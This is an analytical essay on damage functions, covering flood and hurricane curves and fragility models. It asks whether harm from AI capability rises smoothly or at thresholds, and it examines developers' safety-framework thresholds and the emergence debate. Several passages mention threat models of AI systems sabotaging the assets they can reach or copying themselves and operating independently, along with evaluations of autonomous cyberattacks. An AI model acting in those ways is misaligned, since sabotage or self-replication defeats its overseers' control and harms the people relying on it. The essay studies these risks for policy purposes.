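# Smooth and threshold-shaped damage functions for AI capability

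## What a damage function is and what shapes it can take

A damage function gives the expected harm at each level of a hazard. Engineers, insurers and climate researchers use damage functions to convert a physical forecast, such as two metres of water in a street, into an expected loss of money or lives. The idea also applies to artificial intelligence if the hazard is capability, meaning what an AI system can do. More capable systems can presumably do more harm, whether criminals use them or they act on their own, but the harm could grow in different ways. It might rise a little with every improvement, or it might stay low for a long while and then jump at some critical level. The "capability thresholds" in AI developers' safety frameworks, which are levels at which the developer promises stronger safeguards, roughly suggest the second shape.

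### From flood depth to AI capability

Flooding is an easy first example because researchers can measure both the hazard and the loss. *Global flood depth-damage functions* (Huizinga, de Moel and Szewczyk, 2017) collects damage curves from many countries and averages them by continent. For homes in Asia, half a metre of water causes 33% of the maximum loss, one metre 49%, two metres 72% and six metres 100%. The first half metre does more damage than the rise from two metres to six. The curve has loss on the vertical axis and water depth on the horizontal axis, where depth is the hazard intensity, or the measured strength of the hazard.

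The loss a damage function gives is an average, and individual losses can differ widely from it. *New insights into US flood vulnerability revealed from flood insurance big data* (Wing, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) compared the standard American curves with over two million insurance claims. Among one-storey houses without a basement, one foot of water cost the median house 11% of its value, but the middle half of the claims ran from 4% to 30%. At five feet, the middle half ran from 19% to 90%. Claims clustered near no loss and near total loss. For Hurricane Ike in 2008, the US Army Corps of Engineers' curve gave total losses of $447.0 million against a recorded $450.0 million, but its estimates for single buildings were off by $34,213 on average, about three quarters of the mean loss. So a damage function can estimate a total accurately and still be nearly useless for predicting any one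 case. There is no reason to expect a damage function for AI to predict single incidents any better, since it would describe the expected harm across many possible incidents.

To draw that function, put capability on the horizontal axis, as measured by benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), by the length of task a system can finish, or by trials with human users. For the vertical axis, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, define the expected harm from one type of attack as a product of three factors:

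expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then add up the products for all the ways the harm can happen. Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and take $50,000 each time they succeed. The expected harm is $1 million a year. If an AI system lets them make 1,500 attempts and succeed 4% of the time, the expected harm rises to $3 million. AI has added only $2 million of that, because the fraud existed before. A damage function for AI therefore starts from a baseline above zero. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same product but splits the attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker. AI can affect these separately, by drawing in new attackers and by speeding up existing ones.

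### Four links between computing power and harm

Because the three factors multiply, a jump in any of them makes the product jump too, unless another factor is zero or drops at the same moment. Laying out the whole chain, from building a system to harm in the world, helps show where a jump could occur.

1. Computing power or time to capability. Developers train systems with more computing power, or simply months pass, and the systems get better. A jump here would mean that a system can do something which a slightly smaller one could not do at all.
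2. Capability to success at a harmful task. This is the chance of success in the product. A jump would mean that a small gain in skill turns near-certain failure into likely success.
3. Success to harm per event. Breaking into one small firm and breaking into a system on which a whole region depends are both "successes", with very different losses.
4. Single events to the total. Here the number of attempts comes in, and so does the question whether one event brings on others.

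A damage function with capability on its axis covers only the last three links. A plot of harm by year also depends on the link from computing power to capability. If harm jumped from one year to the next, capability might have jumped while the damage function sloped gently, or capability might have grown steadily across a steep part of the function. We can't tell which happened from the plot alone.

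The link from capability to success can also mislead, because it depends on how someone defines success. Civil engineers face the same problem when they define failure. *Beyond the Factor of Safety* (Schultz, Gouldby and colleagues, 2010) explains that a structure "fails" when it passes a limit that engineers chose, so it can fail without falling down. Specialists in earthquake risk often use several such limits and sort buildings into fully serviceable, serviceable but impaired, not serviceable, and collapsed. A pass-or-fail definition always puts a jump in the record of a single case, even when the underlying damage was gradual.

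Jumps in the damage from single events can disappear in the total. In *Damage functions for climate-related hazards*, Prahl, Rybski and colleagues (2016) write the damage to one item as g(x − λ), where x is the hazard intensity and λ is the item's own threshold, below which g is zero. The damage to a whole city is the average of g(x − λ) over all its items. In their starkest example, death in a heatwave, the function for one person can only be a step from 0 to 1, but mortality in Bologna climbs gradually once the apparent temperature passes about 20 °C, because people differ in how much heat they can bear.

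### The main shapes

Write x for the hazard intensity and D(x) for the expected harm. Most of the argument about AI turns on four shapes:

- Linear: D(x) = a·x. Every extra unit of intensity adds the same harm.
- Power law: D(x) = a·xⁿ. Doubling the intensity multiplies the harm by 2ⁿ.
- Logistic: D(x) = D_max / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))). This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half of its upper level D_max at x₀. The larger k is, the steeper the rise.
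- Step: D(x) = 0 below x₀, and D(x) = D_max from x₀ upwards.

Real hazards do not come with a label that names their shape, and hurricane damage is a good illustration, since researchers have described it in at least three ways. The meteorologist Emanuel (2011), in *Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American losses grow with the ninth power of wind speed. On that curve a wind 10% stronger does about 2.4 times the damage, and a wind twice as strong does 512 times the damage. In *Maximum wind speeds and US hurricane losses* the relationship is exponential instead, with losses growing by 5% for each extra metre per second. Emanuel himself uses a curve with an upper limit, on the ground that a storm cannot destroy more than all of a property:

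f = v³ / (1 + v³), with v = (V − 50) / 100 for winds above 50 knots

Here V is the wind speed in knots and f is the share of property value lost. The loss is zero below 50 knots and one half at 150 knots. He calls this function highly idealized. The three curves measure slightly different things, so they need not contradict each other.

Steepness and thresholds are separate properties, and a hazard can have either one without the other. The ninth-power curve is extremely steep but has no threshold, since a 10% rise in wind multiplies the damage by 2.4 whether it starts from 60 knots or from 120. Emanuel's curve has a threshold at 50 knots, but damage rises slowly just above it. By the formula, a property loses 0.1% of its value at 60 knots, 1.5% at 75 and 11% at 100.

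A curve's steepness can be measured by its transition width, the range of intensity over which harm rises from 10% to 90% of its upper level. A narrower width means a steeper curve. For Emanuel's formula, the range runs from about 98 to 258 knots, a width of 160 knots. He also tries a more fragile version, in which property loses half its value at 110 knots and the width is 96 knots. A logistic curve has a width of 4.39/k, and a step has a width of zero. Power laws and exponentials have no transition width because they never level off.

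Engineers have long used something similar. Schultz and colleagues describe a method from 1991 American guidance on levees, in which engineers mark two water levels, one where the levee has about a 15% chance of failing and one where it has about an 85% chance, and draw a straight line between them.

### A step as the limit of a smooth curve

Smooth and step-shaped curves belong to one family, and the easiest way to see this is the fragility curve, which gives the chance that something fails at each level of load. The usual formula is

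P = Φ(ln(x/θ)/β)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (the S-curve that belongs to the bell curve), θ is the load at which the chance of failure is one half, and β is the spread of the possible failure points around θ, on a logarithmic scale. According to GEM's *Lognormal Fragility Functions*, a page of software documentation for earthquake risk, it is the most widely used model in earthquake engineering.

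When θ is 100 and β is 0.1, the chance of failure is 1.3% at a load of 80 and 97% at a load of 120. Someone who saw only those two results would think there was a threshold between them. When β is 0.6, the same loads give 35% and 62%, which wouldn't suggest a threshold. The chance of failure rises from 10% to 90% between loads of 88 and 114 when β is 0.1, and between 46 and 216 when β is 0.6. In general, the load at 90% is e^(2.56β) times the load at 10%, which is a factor of 1.3 for β = 0.1 and 4.7 for β = 0.6. With β = 0.01, the same rise happens between 98.7 and 101.3, and as β approaches zero the curve becomes a step. Whether a hazard has a threshold is therefore partly a matter of degree, which depends on β.

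For buildings, the spread seems to be well above zero. GEM's software uses a default of 0.30 for differences between buildings and another 0.30 for uncertainty about the damage state. If these are independent, they combine to about 0.42, which stretches the transition over a factor of three even before allowing for differences between earthquakes. Nobody has a comparable default for AI misuse.

β also has two readings, and they are easy to mix up. Schultz and colleagues treat the spread as uncertainty about how much load a structure can take. They note that the geometry and materials of an existing structure are fixed facts, which engineers could in principle know. A particular levee may well give way at one particular water level. The curve is smooth because nobody knows which level, and the people who live behind the levee will still experience a step. With a thousand different levees,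 by contrast, the same smooth curve can describe the share that give way at each water level, and the losses really do mount gradually. The expected harm per levee is identical in both cases. For AI this means that a smooth curve of expected harm does not by itself rule out a cliff. It may only mean that the cliff's position is unknown.

### Four meanings of "threshold"

Much confusion in this area comes from using the word "threshold" in several senses. In the strictest sense, a threshold is a discontinuity, where harm jumps from one value to another at a single level of the hazard. The death of a single person in the heatwave model is an example. The pure form is the step function, which is flat on either side of the jump.

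More often people mean a steep continuous rise, such as the fragility curve with β = 0.1. Harm still passes through intermediate values, which fine enough measurements could detect. With coarse measurements or only a few data points, the rise looks the same as a discontinuity.

A tipping point is a level beyond which a change reinforces itself and is hard to reverse. For example, when water pours over an earthen levee, it cuts a gap that lets through more water, which widens the gap. Lowering the river by a few centimetres would not close the breach, although doing so an hour earlier would have prevented it. The same river level can therefore go with two very different amounts of harm, depending on what happened before. An ordinary damage function gives only one amount of harm for each level of hazard, so it would also have to include time to fully describe a tipping point.

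Finally, a threshold can be a line that people draw because they have to make a decision. Meteorologists sort hurricanes into five categories by wind speed, although storms don't change abruptly at the boundaries. Emanuel points out that the top category has no upper limit, so storms within it could grow stronger and do more damage while the number of top-category storms stayed the same.

Anterola and colleagues propose the same kind of line for AI. They argue that a developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network is distinguishable from zero. They chose a yes-or-no rule because a specific rate, such as 5%, would invite endless dispute. They also believe the line marks a real change, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten trials and Anthropic's Claude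 Mythos Preview in six of ten.

That is decent evidence for a fast rise but rather weak evidence for a discontinuity, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail ten trials in a row about a third of the time. The success rate also keeps climbing, with no plateau so far, as evaluators let a model process more text during the attack. The proposal therefore has to fix a text budget, which it sets at 100 million tokens (word fragments). With a different budget, the first model to succeed could be a different one. A sharp line can still be a sensible way to act on a quantity that varies smoothly, so this doesn't make the rule a bad one.

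### The problem of the axis

Depth and wind speed are measured in units of equal size, so the distance from one metre to two equals the distance from two to three, but capability has no such unit. Murray and colleagues consider a direct formula from capability to risk infeasible. Instead, they rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and ask experts, for about five of these tasks, how likely (say) a successful malware attack would be if this were the hardest task a model could reliably solve. They then join the answers into a curve. Because the curve's horizontal axis is a ranking, it shows which tasks are harder but not how much harder. Joining five points also produces a smooth-looking line regardless of how the risk changes between them.

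One axis of capability may not be enough. Anterola and colleagues note that finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them advance at different rates. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits, according to one outside analysis, but its lead at finding vulnerabilities was less clear.

Even with a single axis, the choice of scale changes how steep a curve looks. In an invented example, capability is the length of task that a system can finish, measured in hours of skilled human work. On the smooth curve, harm reaches 10% of its upper level at 10 hours and 90% at 20 hours. On the step curve, it jumps from zero to its upper level at 14 hours. The table shows both curves against hours, the logarithm of hours, and the score on an imaginary test that contains many tasks of between 10 and 20 hours.

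| Scale for capability | Smooth curve: position of the 10% and 90% points along the scale | Smooth curve: transition width as a share of the scale | Step curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, from 0 to 1,000 | 1% and 2% | 1% | jumps from 0 to 100% |
| Logarithm of hours, from 1 to 1,000 | 33% and 43% | 10% | jumps from 0 to 100% |
| Test score, from 0 to 100 | 20% and 80% | 60% | jumps from 0 to 100% |

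The smooth curve looks like a cliff when capability is plotted in plain hours and like a gentle slope when it is plotted as the test score, although the harm is the same. Any continuous, steadily rising curve becomes a straight line if capability is measured by the harm that goes with it. Continuous rescaling cannot remove the step, because however much it stretches the range around 14 hours, the values just below and just above that point stay 100 percentage points apart. A claim that harm rises steeply with capability is therefore incomplete without a stated scale, whereas a claim that harm is discontinuous in capability describes the world regardless of which continuous scale is used.

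One way to fix this is to measure the width against something that has a unit, or at least a natural size, such as months, dollars of computing power, or the gap between one model and the next. If a developer's current model can finish 8-hour tasks and its successor can finish 24-hour tasks, that single release crosses the smooth curve's entire transition, from below 10% of the harm to above 90%. This is true on all three scales in the table, because rescaling moves the two models along with the curve. For anyone deciding on that release, the smooth curve and the step are then nearly equivalent.

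## What the capability thresholds in safety frameworks assume

An AI developer's safety framework sets out how the company will manage the risk of severe harm from its models. Most frameworks consist largely of what Anthropic (2026) calls if-then commitments, under which the developer adds stricter safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Such a rule is a step, because the developer owes the extra safeguards only once the model reaches that capability. Harm may still rise smoothly across the same threshold, as the risk of a crash does when a driver passes the speed limit.

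### The thresholds of three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards (the technical documents it publishes with new models) label CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could then do work for which it would have to recruit one of perhaps hundreds of leading specialists worldwide if the best AI models were still those of 2023.

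OpenAI has two capability levels for each type of risk. Its 2025 post *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new pathways without precedent. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, but a Critical model needs them during development. In an August 2026 post, OpenAI defined a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

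These thresholds are fairly old by the field's standards. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, and the 2025 revision dropped the lower two, Low and Medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, concedes that these two could be called non-functional, since every decent model was by then at least Medium, but defends them because they had helped people think about different models' capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023.

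Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, these are the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. For biological and similar weapons, a model reaches the level when its help to actors with low to medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale.

### Capability wording and risk wording

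A capability threshold is a point on the horizontal axis of a damage function's graph, and a risk threshold is a point on the vertical axis. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared the two in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, since harm is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

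OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is worded almost entirely in terms of capability. It describes what the model can do to a computer system, without reference to who might use it or how much damage would follow. CB-1 and CB-2 are also capability thresholds, but each specifies a type of user and a scale of damage as well. Google DeepMind's wording belongs mostly on the vertical axis, which measures harm, because an evaluator has to estimate the harm to tell whether a model has reached the threshold.

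In practice the companies use both capability tests and arguments about risk. Anthropic pairs CB-1 with an industry-wide standard that a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The CB-2 standard extends this to threat actors with more resources. The capability test therefore determines when a developer has to make an argument about risk. In addition to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains risk tiers and a separate step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

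### Whether the wording implies a jump in harm

None of the three companies' wordings states that harm jumps at the threshold, although CB-2 comes fairly close to implying it. If scarce expertise is the main barrier to new weapons, a model that supplies it might raise the number of teams that could make a serious attempt from very few to many. That rise would be steep, but it would be a discontinuity only if the model replaced the specialist all at once. Models may well learn some parts of a specialist's work before others, and Anthropic's definition lists several separate stages of that work.

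Whether a model meets CB-1 depends on the meaning of "significantly", which has no natural cutoff. Raising a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 2% is some help, raising it to 20% is a lot, and the threshold lies somewhere in between.

OpenAI's two levels correspond to different changes in the sum of attempts × chance of success × harm per success. A High model increases existing terms by making existing attacks more frequent or more successful. A Critical model adds a new term. This need not make the sum jump, because the new term can start near zero, as losses do just above the threshold in Emanuel's hurricane curve. For example, a model could make a new kind of cyberattack possible that at first hardly ever works.

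Google DeepMind's wording implies the least about the shape of the damage function. Any curve that rises far enough will pass the level at which the additional harm counts as severe, whether it rises suddenly or gradually.

Other parts of Anthropic's policy fit a smooth damage function better than a threshold-shaped one. For the threshold covering AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and might sabotage them, Anthropic expects the developer's safety argument to be relatively simple while the risk is "merely plausible" and to include more kinds of evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. In March 2025, Anthropic also wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", to explain why it would no longer define a whole new set of tests for each level in advance. That remark is not stronger evidence for a smooth function, because it leaves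 open how harm rises within any one field.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) provides a little evidence on the other side, listing among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". But that would be a jump in capability as computing power increases, and harm could still rise smoothly with capability.

### Lines that mark a tolerable risk

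If harm rises smoothly, a threshold can still mark the point where it passes what a company or a society will tolerate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would derive capability thresholds this way, and Anthropic has described its policy in similar terms. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels".

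On this reading, where the threshold belongs depends on a value judgment, and the shape of the curve determines how much that judgment matters. Suppose harm follows the power law D(x) = a·xⁿ, and one person tolerates twice as much harm as another. Their thresholds then differ by a factor of 2^(1/n). If n is 1, the more tolerant person sets the threshold at twice the capability. If n is 9, as in Nordhaus's estimate for hurricanes, the two thresholds are only 8% apart. A capability threshold is therefore a good substitute for a risk threshold where the curve is steep. Where the curve is gentle, moderate disagreement about acceptable risk leads to large disagreement about the capability threshold.

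The tolerable-risk reading probably fits the documents better than any claim about a jump, but it is difficult to check because Anthropic gives no number for "significantly more likely" or "acceptable". Anthropic also set at least one threshold before it had worked out the harm involved. The first version of its policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate independently. In 2024 Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint that only triggers further evaluation. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed these capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards.

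### Triggers set early

A developer might also deliberately set a threshold below the dangerous level to leave time to prepare. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky uses "tripwire" for a capability that should trigger new safeguards. He pairs tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that a developer could in principle run.

The faster models improve, the earlier the trigger has to be. In a hypothetical example, a model becomes too dangerous to release without safeguards at a score of 100, and scores rise by 5 points a month. The developer tests its models every six months and needs four months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test, and the safeguards are ready ten months later, when scores have risen by 50 points. The trigger therefore has to be at 50 or lower. The calculation is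 the same whether harm jumps from zero at 100 or rises smoothly and becomes intolerable there, so an early trigger is compatible with both shapes.

It does, however, require a predictable path from computing power to capability. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, measured in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). The policy's history page (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 admission that the company's tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal because capability at the time was improving "more smoothly with scale". If capability had jumped, a safe test result at one model size would have offered little assurance about the next.

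The idea of early triggers also explains the testing better than it explains the thresholds. CB-1 describes a model that can already give significant help, so any safety margin has to come from how the developer tests for it. Google DeepMind explicitly builds in a margin with "early warning" tests, whose alert levels are meant to be reached before the critical capability level. Anthropic's 2026 policy mentions that earlier and easier thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible for automated research, which would be a step towards a graduated system.

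### Signals for companies and governments

A threshold can be useful simply because everyone can see it. Anthropic wrote that it had hoped its thresholds would be good points at which to move from its own safeguards to industry-wide ones. When it reached a threshold, the company would protect its own model and use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act.

This use of thresholds doesn't require a jump in harm. If anything, a smooth curve makes an agreed line more necessary, because there is no obvious place to stop. But the line has to be in the same place for everyone and easy to verify, which is the reason Anterola and colleagues gave for a yes-or-no rule.

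InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards under which companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass a set capability limit. They want to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. They may well describe a smooth trend inside one company, but two companies could not yet use them to agree on whether they had crossed a limit.

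### How the thresholds have worked in practice

Developers have repeatedly switched on safeguards without concluding that a model had crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against weapons-related requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. According to a catalogue summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model provided the level of help those safeguards were meant to guard against. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*.

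By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that thresholds fixed in advance were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It described a "zone of ambiguity", using biology as the example. Its models passed most of the quick and easy tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This uncertainty was enough reason for the company to protect its own models as a precaution, but not enough to persuade others, since "we are not sure" is a weak case for action by a whole industry.

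The same thing happened with a threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that in November, because of what it expected from future models, Anthropic declared that a later version of the threshold, based on the pace of progress, had been met.

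For months it has been unclear whether Anthropic's models have crossed the CB-2 threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both CB-1 and CB-2 even though it considered only CB-1 met. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, the generally available counterpart to Mythos 5.1.

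Tests for CB-2 are slow, and their results don't clearly show whether a model has reached it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of dated from May. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2, released in November. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of CB-2 but complains that outsiders cannot tell what score would have been enough.

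Anthropic also changed the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two days before the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the earlier description focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and the new one concerns whether a model can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification that better tracks the threat it is worried about. That may be so, but a model could meet the old description without meeting the new one. If harm rose sharply at an obvious point near CB-2, Anthropic would presumably have found that point easier to describe.

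OpenAI and its critics disagree about what its framework requires when a model crosses a capability threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that critics said the company had failed to add the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. On OpenAI's interpretation, the requirement depends on two capabilities, so a model can be well past the threshold for one of them without triggering it.

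GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far of a model crossing a threshold. In early August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI announced that preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, after it had "gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations". OpenAI attributed the change to having learned more about the model, not to a sudden increase in Astra's capability.

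### Why a blurred crossing leaves the shape of harm open

Harm could still have a cliff that evaluators don't notice, because they look for the crossing by measuring capability, and the cliff would show up only in measurements of harm. In another invented example, the threshold is a test score of 100, and evaluators measure a model's true score with a standard error of 10 points. The table shows four models under two assumptions about harm: either it jumps from zero to $1 billion at a score of 100, or every point adds $10 million.

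| Estimated score | Chance that the true score is above 100 | Likely verdict | Harm at the estimated score, step | Harm at the estimated score, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 7% | probably not crossed | $0 | $0.85 billion |
| 95 | 31% | cannot rule it out | $0 | $0.95 billion |
| 105 | 69% | probably crossed | $1 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 115 | 93% | crossed | $1 billion | $1.15 billion |

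The verdicts are the same under both assumptions, so they are not evidence for either. If the standard error were a tenth of a point, every verdict in the table would be clear, even if harm rose linearly.

A long period of doubt does show that models improve in small increments compared with the error of the tests. If scores between 85 and 115 are too close to call and each new model adds 5 points, about six models will land in that range. If each adds 50 points, at most one will. Better tests or bigger jumps between models would shorten the period of doubt. Vague wording in a threshold lengthens it, because even a perfect test can't settle whether a model's help is "significant".

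The real cases seem to involve both causes. Astra's change of status looks like a measurement problem that more testing solved. Three Mythos models from June to November stayed below the CB-2 threshold but close enough to cause doubt, which suggests modest gains as well as weak tests. The evaluators did not observe in either case how many attacks would follow or how much damage they would do.

Evidence about the shape of harm has to come from the later links in the chain, and the companies' documents contain only a little of it. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2 but wrote that without its safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If that is right, the danger from such actors had already begun to rise before the threshold, and a step function that stays flat until CB-2 is wrong. However, this is an expert judgment about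 uplift rather than a measurement of harm, and a steep rise could still come later.

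## Whether capabilities appear suddenly or gradually

How capability grows with computing power determines how much warning anyone gets of harm, although it is not part of the damage function itself. If capability grows smoothly, a developer can anticipate a steep part of the damage function several models in advance. If capability jumps, a single training run can move a model from one end of the curve to the other, even where harm rises gently with capability. Researchers have debated this since 2022 under the name "emergence", which means the appearance in larger models of abilities that smaller models seemed to lack.

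### Abilities that seemed to switch on

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or word fragment). Its average error, called the loss, falls steadily as developers use more computing power to train it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected practical abilities that did not follow this pattern. It plotted test scores against training compute, measured in FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations). The scores stayed at the level of random guessing over a wide range of compute, then rose well above it.

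In one test, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did much better at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at about 10²³ FLOPs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with around 10²² FLOPs or fewer did no better than guessing, and models with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did substantially better.

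Flat scores across smaller models can be a poor basis for forecasting how a larger one will perform. GPT-3 failed a language test called Word in Context even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture was to blame. Google's PaLM later passed with about eight times the compute and without the kind of major architectural change they had suggested.

Better data or a better method can lower the model size at which an ability appears, sometimes by a lot, and Wei and colleagues did not claim that this size is fixed. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers, but training models to write out their intermediate steps started to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters.

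### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer has n tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p. The test gives a point only if the whole answer matches exactly. If the errors are independent of each other, then

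chance of a correct answer = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

By the product rule, if every one of n steps must succeed, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances for each step. A model that gets half of its tokens right produces a perfect 20-token answer about once in a million attempts. Its success rate rises to 1% at 80% accuracy per token, 12% at 90%, and 82% at 99%.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power law with model size, so that a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The chance p of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), and the chance of getting all n right is e^(−n × loss). A score that gives partial credit can instead count the wrong tokens. Their expected number is about n(1 − p), which falls in proportion to the error rate on a single token.

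The table works this through for an invented family of models whose loss halves whenever they become ten times larger.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of a perfect 5-token answer | Chance of a perfect 20-token answer | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | under 0.0001% | 16.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | under 0.0001% | 11.0 |
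| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 0.03% | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 14% | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 37% | 1.0 |

The number of wrong tokens falls with each increase in size, but the models seem unable to produce a perfect 20-token answer until they are 1,000 times larger than the smallest. On a 1,000-question test, the model of size 100 would most likely score zero, because it would average one right answer in almost 3,000 questions.

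Longer answers also delay the rise in accuracy without making it steeper as model size increases. The 20-token column is the 5-token column moved down by two rows. For an answer of any length, the loss has to fall by a factor of about 22 for accuracy to climb from 10% to 90%. Longer answers do make the rise steeper when accuracy is plotted against the chance of getting one token right. Accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% as that chance goes from 63% to 98% for 5-token answers, and from 89% to 99.5% for 20-token answers. The product rule therefore makes success rise steeply with the skill at each step, but whether success rises steeply with model size depends on how fast that skill improves.

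If the rise is not especially steep in model size, it must look sudden partly for other reasons, one of which is the small number of models. The four GPT-3 versions that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so a lot of gradual improvement could occur between those two points on the graph.

Real scores also look less dramatic when converted to success rates per step. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites results by Deep Ganguli and colleagues on three-digit addition, where models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If each answer took three independent steps, the chance of success per step would be roughly 22%, 43% and 93%. Progress is still fast by this measure, but the smallest model no longer appears to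 lack the ability.

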